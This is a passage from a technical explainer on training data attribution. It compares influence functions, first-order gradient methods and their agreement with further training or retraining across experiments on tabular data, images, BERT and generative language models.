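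Curvature can matter even for simple models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, because pixel values, and therefore the dot products between images, are never negative. With it, many of those images turned out to be harmful.

### Whether the methods measure sensitivity or contribution

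Wei and colleagues infer from these derivations that gradient-based methods are better suited to measuring a final model's sensitivity than to estimating what retraining would do. This does not follow from the derivations alone, because the same formula can approximate more than one quantity. For example, when the loss is strictly convex and the model is at its minimum, the standard formula approximates further training and retraining equally well.

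Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a small convolutional network that had not converged. They removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, then trained for 30,000 more steps from the existing parameters instead of starting again. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. The experiment measured how sensitive the trained model was to removing an image during further training, although people often cite it as evidence that influence functions can replace retraining.

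There is also evidence that these methods provide some information about contribution. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it on 400 subsets of the data. The linear datamodeling score, which compares predicted and actual outputs across such subsets, was 0.26 for EK-FAC, 0.39 for SOURCE, which uses a few checkpoints, and 0.98 for MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run. EK-FAC's result is well above zero, but people with the training history can make far more accurate predictions. *Bergson* recommends the method closest to full differentiation that is practical. For models such as Llama and Qwen, whose makers release only the final checkpoint, that mostly leaves influence functions.

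### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining, but the quantity they identified differs from Wei's. They split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three are differences in what is being estimated: starting from the trained parameters, adding damping, and using a model that has not converged. The other two are errors in the Taylor expansion and in solving for the inverse. For most networks they tested, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the three differences.

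They therefore defined a target that builds in all three differences, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ, θᶠ) − εL(zᵢ; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θᶠ‖²,

with ε = 1/n for complete removal, because this version averages the loss. Dⱼ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new prediction on example j has moved from the given model's prediction. For squared error it is simply half the squared difference between the two predictions. The objective raises the loss on zᵢ while holding the other predictions and the parameters in place. Because the given model already minimizes the divergence, no further training on the rest of the data takes place.

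On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared the changes in test loss that influence functions predicted with three actual changes. The table shows the correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the example | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
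| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The middle column does not fit Wei's inference well. On three networks, the predictions match further training clearly better than they match retraining, but on ResNet-20 they match both about equally badly, and on VGG13 they match further training worse. However, Bae and colleagues did not average these runs over random orders of the data and removed only 20 examples per network, so the correlations are noisy.

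Wei and colleagues object that the proximal Bregman objective is non-standard and that its designers tailored it to be close to influence functions. Further training uses an ordinary loss and is more general. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the last column as independent evidence that influence functions are accurate, because the proximal Bregman objective shares most of the assumptions behind influence functions. But Wei and colleagues also cite agreement with gradient-based methods to support further training as a standard, including averaging over random orders.

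A tailored gold standard can still be reasonable. In the 100-target illustration, removing the target of 5 under the proximal Bregman objective shifts the parameter by −0.0354. The standard formula gives −0.035, which is closer to this result than it was to the result of actual further training. Removing the target of 1.8 shifts the parameter by −0.0030, which makes that example helpful, whereas further training to convergence makes it harmful, so the two gold standards can disagree even about the sign. Someone who wants to understand the model as it stands might reasonably prefer to hold its other predictions fixed, while someone who plans to train it further should prefer Wei's standard of further training.

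The proximal Bregman account of Bae and colleagues also explains the Gauss-Newton matrix better than Wei's derivation, which treats the matrix as an approximation to the Hessian. In the proximal Bregman account, the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact rate at which the solution starts to move as zᵢ loses weight, and only the extrapolation to complete removal is approximate. This account is still widely used. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied EK-FAC to large language models, adopted it, and so did *Steering by Influence* (2026), which weights training data by influence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a classical way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original derivation.

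### Randomness as the object of study

Mlodozeniec and colleagues connect influence functions to the original training run. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows the run step by step and calculates how the final parameters would change if one example had slightly less weight. At each step, the curvature shrinks the accumulated effect, and a batch containing the example adds to it. The shifts in the two-parameter table follow the same rule, with the example in every batch.

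In June 2025 they proved that under certain conditions this effect converges to the influence function formula, plus a part in directions where the loss is flat. The loss need not be convex, but training must approach a local minimum quickly enough, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and the example's gradient must have no component in the flat directions. In a regression test, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training.

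This result partly connects sensitivity to contribution. If training has nearly reached a local minimum, the influence function at the final model also estimates the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight throughout the original run. The theorem does not cover models whose training stopped well short of a minimum. The part of this effect in the flat directions depends on the training history, although it barely changed the output in the regression test.

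Wei and colleagues treat the randomness of training as a nuisance and average it away, but it is central for Mlodozeniec and colleagues. They view training as drawing a model at random from a distribution, and the purpose of attribution as predicting how removing an example changes that distribution. In a small regression problem, removing one example changed the average prediction the most, but removing a different example changed the distribution as a whole the most. Removing the second example changed the average only modestly but made the predictions much more variable, so a score based on the average would understate its importance.

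They also dispute the view that influence functions fail to predict the effects of leave-one-out retraining, which they call "not broken, just noisy". In a later version of the paper, predicted and actual effects were almost uncorrelated for individual training runs, but their averages over many runs correlated well. These predictions came from unrolled differentiation, so someone with only the final model could not reproduce them.

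Another of their experiments suggests that influence scores from one model may not be the best guide even to retraining that model. They removed 5,000 images from an image classifier's training set, choosing those whose removal should most reduce the validation loss. Accuracy improved more when they chose the images by scores averaged over ten models than when they chose separately for each model by its own scores. A user with one downloaded model cannot average over models, but can still start many further-training runs from it. The spread of the results would show whether an example makes the model's future behavior more or less predictable.

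## How close the approximations come in experiments

Wei and colleagues tested eight gradient-based methods by comparing their scores with further-training scores for the same examples. The methods were Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos, conjugate gradient, EK-FAC, DataInf, TRAK with one model, and two versions of LiSSA, one using the Gauss-Newton matrix and the other the true Hessian.

Wei and colleagues used six datasets. Concrete and Energy are regression tasks, predicting the strength of concrete and the energy efficiency of buildings, while FICO and Folktables are classification tasks. For each of these four tabular datasets, they trained a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units. They also trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and fine-tuned BERT on the film reviews of SST-2.

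Wei and colleagues left out training examples one at a time, 100 on each tabular dataset and 50 on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. They repeated every run with 100 random orders of the data. The output was the loss on a test example, for 100 test examples per dataset, or the whole test set for Concrete and Energy. They measured agreement repeatedly during further training, so each method has a curve instead of a single result. They published these curves as plots, with few numbers.

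### The measure of agreement

For each test example, further training gives a list of scores a, and a gradient-based method gives a list of estimates â. Wei and colleagues compare the two lists using cosine similarity, a·â / (‖a‖‖â‖). The similarity is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Wei and colleagues preferred cosine similarity to rank correlation because their derivations predict the sign and relative size of each score as well as the order. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the overall scale, which helps because Grad-Dot includes an arbitrary factor of 1/λ. But adding a constant to every score can lower it. If three examples have further-training scores of −1, 0 and 1, then estimates of 1, 2 and 3 have a perfect rank correlation but a cosine similarity of only 0.38.

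On Folktables and SST-2, subtracting the output of the full-data run left a shared error in the scores that made the curves very noisy. For the main results, Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted the average of the leave-one-out runs instead, so the scores for each test example average to zero. On the other four datasets, the two adjustments gave similar curves.

Wei and colleagues don't describe any such centring for the gradient-based scores, so a method can have a lower similarity score even if it gets every difference between examples right. Rank correlation doesn't have this problem, and the overall pattern was similar when they repeated the analysis with it.

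### Early peaks and flat curves

| Method | Agreement with further training |
|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | Among the highest at the start, then declines |
| Grad-Cos | Also declines, and is generally lower than Grad-Dot |
| DataInf | Close to Grad-Dot and generally slightly higher |
| Conjugate gradient | Steady or rising, but below the first-order peak; too slow to run on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 |
| LiSSA, Gauss-Newton | Close to conjugate gradient on Concrete, Energy and FICO; weaker on the other datasets |
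| LiSSA, true Hessian | Consistently worse than the Gauss-Newton version; ran out of memory on SST-2 |
| EK-FAC | Worse than LiSSA on Concrete, Energy and FICO; as good or better on the other datasets |
| TRAK with one model | Poor |

Grad-Dot ignores curvature, so its decline is expected. The decline was faster on some datasets than on others, and Wei and colleagues suggest that this depends on how far the given model is from a stationary point. A model far from one changes more in further training, which makes a first-order approximation less accurate.

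In their slides, Wei and colleagues describe influence functions as "more persistent but never as good". This is true when they are compared with the first-order methods at their peak, but not at every length of training. On Folktables, conjugate gradient eventually overtook Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos and DataInf.

How long the agreement lasts also depends on the optimizer. When Wei and colleagues used Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent for further training on the tabular datasets, the agreement of conjugate gradient and LiSSA with the results peaked and then declined on Concrete and Energy. Someone who has to guess the optimizer therefore cannot know whether to expect this decline.

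DataInf behaves like a first-order method even though its designers built it to use curvature. The reason is visible in its formula. Write t for the test gradient in one layer of the network, gₖ for the gradient of training example k in that layer, and λₗ for the layer's damping. The score of example k is then

Σₗ (1/λₗ) [ t·gₖ − (1/n) Σᵢ (t·gᵢ)(gᵢ·gₖ) / (λₗ + ‖gᵢ‖²) ].

The first term in the brackets is Grad-Dot for that layer, and the second is a correction averaged over the training examples. Example i contributes much to the correction only if its gradient overlaps with both the test gradient and the gradient of k, and contributions of opposite sign cancel. In these experiments, the cosine similarity between the DataInf and Grad-Dot scores was typically above 0.95, so the correction was apparently small and DataInf's good results are not evidence that curvature helps.

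Wei and colleagues give two reasons for TRAK's poor results. The method works much better with an ensemble of trained models, and its designers judged it by how well it predicted the outputs of retrained models. Wei and colleagues also had to write their own version of TRAK for the two regression datasets.

### Images and text

Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than on the tabular datasets. To find out why, Wei and colleagues sorted the further-training scores for each test example and averaged the sorted lists. On FICO and Folktables, the scores were roughly symmetric around zero, with some large values at both ends. On CIFAR-10, the scores had a long positive tail and hardly any negative tail, and this became more pronounced between the first and the eleventh step of further training. On SST-2, nearly all the scores were close to zero, apart from one or two at each end.

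The large scores on SST-2 probably belong to the two training sentences that were most influential for almost every test sentence. When two of the 50 scores are much larger than the rest, the cosine similarity depends mostly on whether a method also gives those two sentences large scores with the right signs. A different sample of 50 sentences could therefore give quite a different result.

Schioppa and colleagues had run a similar test earlier with BERT on SST-2 and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, reduced the weight of one training example at a time, and correlated the predicted and actual changes in test loss after each step. They repeated this with nine selections of examples. For BERT, the correlation was high for the first few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was lower from the start and declined steadily.

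Both groups found that predictions get worse as training continues, but their results for BERT start from very different levels. One likely reason is that Schioppa and colleagues used an intervention about 670 times as strong, which makes its effect much easier to measure. They subtracted a hundredth of the training example's loss from every batch, while Wei and colleagues subtracted that loss divided by the number of training examples, about 67,000. Schioppa and colleagues also combined all pairs of training and test examples into one correlation, which can be high because a method predicts which test examples are easily affected, even if it ranks the training examples badly for each one.

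They attribute the fading to the drift between runs with slightly different losses, and they proved an upper bound on the distance between the two sets of parameters,

Cε S (1 + exp(2AS)),

where ε is the change in the example's weight, S is the sum of the learning rates of all the steps so far, and A and C are constants that depend on the loss. An upper bound can be far too pessimistic, so they also measured the distance after giving 16 training examples extra weight. It did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

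The curves for conjugate gradient and LiSSA stay steady on the tabular datasets, so fading is not inevitable. Averaging over 100 orders of the data may be part of the reason, since Schioppa and colleagues used a single fixed order for each comparison. Averaging would remove much of any drift that differs from one order to another.

### The effect of averaging

To measure the effect of averaging, Wei and colleagues divided their 100 random orders into smaller groups, computed further-training scores from each group, and then took the highest point of each method's curve. Agreement rose with the number of orders on every dataset, and most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 orders. The gains were largest for the first-order methods and DataInf, and especially noticeable on SST-2.

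A simple calculation shows why the gains level off. If the noise in a single run had four times the variance of the real differences between examples, even a perfect method would have a similarity of only about 0.45 to scores from one order. The similarity would rise to about 0.85 with 10 orders, 0.91 with 20 and 0.98 with 100.

Wei and colleagues take the increase as support for including the average in their gold standard. It does show that gradient-based methods predict something stable across orders. But reducing the noise in a measurement will raise its agreement with any reasonable estimate of its mean, so the increase doesn't settle whether the mean is the right definition of sensitivity.

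### Agreement with retraining

Wei and colleagues also compared the methods with leave-one-out retraining from scratch on the Concrete and Energy datasets. The gradient-based scores were nearly uncorrelated with the retraining results, which they see as a stark contrast with the results for further training. This fits their view that these methods are better suited to measuring sensitivity than contribution.

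The comparison is useful because it changes the target while keeping the datasets and methods the same. However, it covers only two small regression datasets. Retraining also adds noise from the random initial parameters to the noise from the random data order, and removing one of several hundred examples may change the output much less than this noise does. If the noise in one retraining run had 400 times the variance of the real differences, a perfect method would reach a similarity of only 0.45 even after averaging 100 runs. A result near zero could therefore mean either that the methods predict retraining badly or that the noise hid the true effects of single examples.

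Results for larger changes to the data suggest that noise is part of the answer. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) retrained models on 100 random halves of their training data and averaged the outputs over several random seeds. Their datasets included Concrete, again with a small network. With an improved estimate of the inverse Hessian, influence functions reached a linear datamodeling score of about 0.5 in many settings. The score often rose to 0.6 when they averaged the influence scores of several trained models.

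A final model's gradients can thus predict some of what retraining would do, at least when the change to the data is large and the noise is averaged out. The result of Wei and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion, that gradient-based scores poorly predict what a single retraining run would do without one particular example.

### Why curvature did not help more

Influence functions never matched the peak reached by first-order methods. This surprised Wei and colleagues, because earlier comparisons, made with access to retraining or checkpoints, had generally found influence functions stronger.

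The first is damping. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA used a damping value λ of 0.01, which gave better agreement than 0.001, and agreement kept rising as λ increased. A very large λ gives the same ranking as Grad-Dot, so we would expect this trend if λ was too small for short runs.

An approximation that Wang and colleagues use for LiSSA gives a rough idea of how much too small the damping, λ, is. On a quadratic loss, stopping after J gradient steps of size α has about the same effect as damping of 1/(αJ). FICO has about 10,000 records, so 200 epochs in batches of 128 come to about 15,000 steps. At Wei and colleagues' learning rate of 0.0001, the matching λ would be about 0.7 at the end of the run and higher before that. A λ of 0.01 would match a run of about a million steps.

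This estimate is crude because a network's loss is not quadratic and each batch adds noise. It still suggests that on FICO the influence functions were predicting the result of a much longer run than the one measured. With λ matched to each length of training, influence functions should be about as accurate as Grad-Dot when training is short. Wei and colleagues suggest using λ to move between first-order and second-order methods, but they did not test this.

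Another possible explanation is a poor estimate of the inverse Hessian. Wang and colleagues start from EK-FAC's estimate and improve it with steps like those of LiSSA. They rescale the steps with EK-FAC so that the estimate converges faster in directions of low curvature. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while plain LiSSA can need thousands. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with scores averaged over several models, the linear datamodeling score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6. They also found that discarding the directions of low curvature made the predictions noticeably worse.

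Poor estimates may therefore have hidden some of the benefit of using curvature in Wei's results for CIFAR-10 and SST-2. This explanation is less convincing for Concrete, Energy and FICO, where conjugate gradient and LiSSA gave similar results, because two such different procedures are unlikely to make the same errors. Directions of low curvature also matter most in long runs, so a more accurate inverse should help less in short ones.

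The third explanation is that a method's accuracy depends on how much training it is used to predict. Curvature matters more the longer training lasts, so a method that uses it can be worse than one that ignores it at predicting a little further training, but better at predicting a full training run.

### Evidence from larger language models

BERT is the only language model in Wei's experiments. Three papers from the autumn of 2026 test gradient-based methods on language models that generate text. They examine which examples the scores pick out, but don't measure how closely the scores agree with further training.

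Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text, with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For test cases that only the model trained on the full text got right, they checked whether attribution methods gave the removed sentences high scores. K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which also corrects for curvature, did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. These results give some support to the third explanation, because the target was what the model learned in its original training.

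Even the better methods often picked sentences that didn't contain the pattern or fact being tested. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", at most 30 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern, compared with up to 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars". For a fact linking two names, such as Paris and France, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the names, and 19 percent mentioned both. Many of the sentences that didn't match were still relevant in some way. Sindlinger and colleagues note that a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

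In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied what two examples have in common when their gradients are similar. They took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and code, and rewrote each set in seven answer formats. The formats fall into three classes: true-or-false judgments, a choice among four options, and structured text in JSON. The resulting 35 datasets let them compare the same task in different formats and different tasks in the same format.

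They computed the gradient of the loss on the answer for 64 examples from each dataset, then averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all pairs of examples from two datasets. To correct for noise, they divided this average by a measure of how similar the gradients were within each dataset. The corrected similarity was about 0.4 for different tasks in the same format class, and about 0 for the same task in different format classes. The pattern held in eight models from four families, and from early in pretraining through fine-tuning.

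Kim and colleagues then looked at the published selections of LESS, a method that chooses fine-tuning data by the similarity of their gradients to those of a target benchmark. LESS had selected 5 percent of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of three targets:

| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Share of the selection relative to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic questions | Multiple choice | 0.9% | 3.7 times |
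| BBH, reasoning problems | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times |
| TydiQA, questions in many languages | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times |

The selections favor the target's format, but format doesn't account for all of them. For MMLU, multiple-choice examples were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool, but they still made up only about 3 percent of the selection.

Grad-Dot may still be a good approximation to further training despite these results. A training step on a multiple-choice example may well make a model better at answering other multiple-choice questions, whatever their subject, and a high Grad-Dot score would then be accurate. But the score would not show that the two examples require the same knowledge. The finding matters less for the user with the film-review classifier, because all the training sentences have the same two possible labels.

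Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark in which they knew the source of every answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on documents about invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. They checked how many of the N documents about a fact were among the N highest-scoring documents for a question about it.

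As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, did well throughout, although the invented names made the task easy.

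Part of the problem was that the cross-entropy gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so the best-learned tokens get almost no weight in the score. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). They also averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one setting with irrelevant documents, the two changes together raised Grad-Dot's share of correct documents from 0.01 to 1.00.

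They also tested the new loss on an existing benchmark of real facts by removing the highest-scoring documents and retraining the model. Changing the loss increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 percent for TRAK. Making both changes increased it from 7 to 23 percent for Grad-Dot and from 30 to 46 percent for EK-FAC. The final model's gradients therefore held more information about the documents' contributions than the standard scores captured.

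The same change may make the scores a worse measure of sensitivity, since a fully learned sentence has little effect on further training. A method that moves such a sentence back to the top of the list is better for finding where a model learned something, but it should agree less well with Wei's gold standard.
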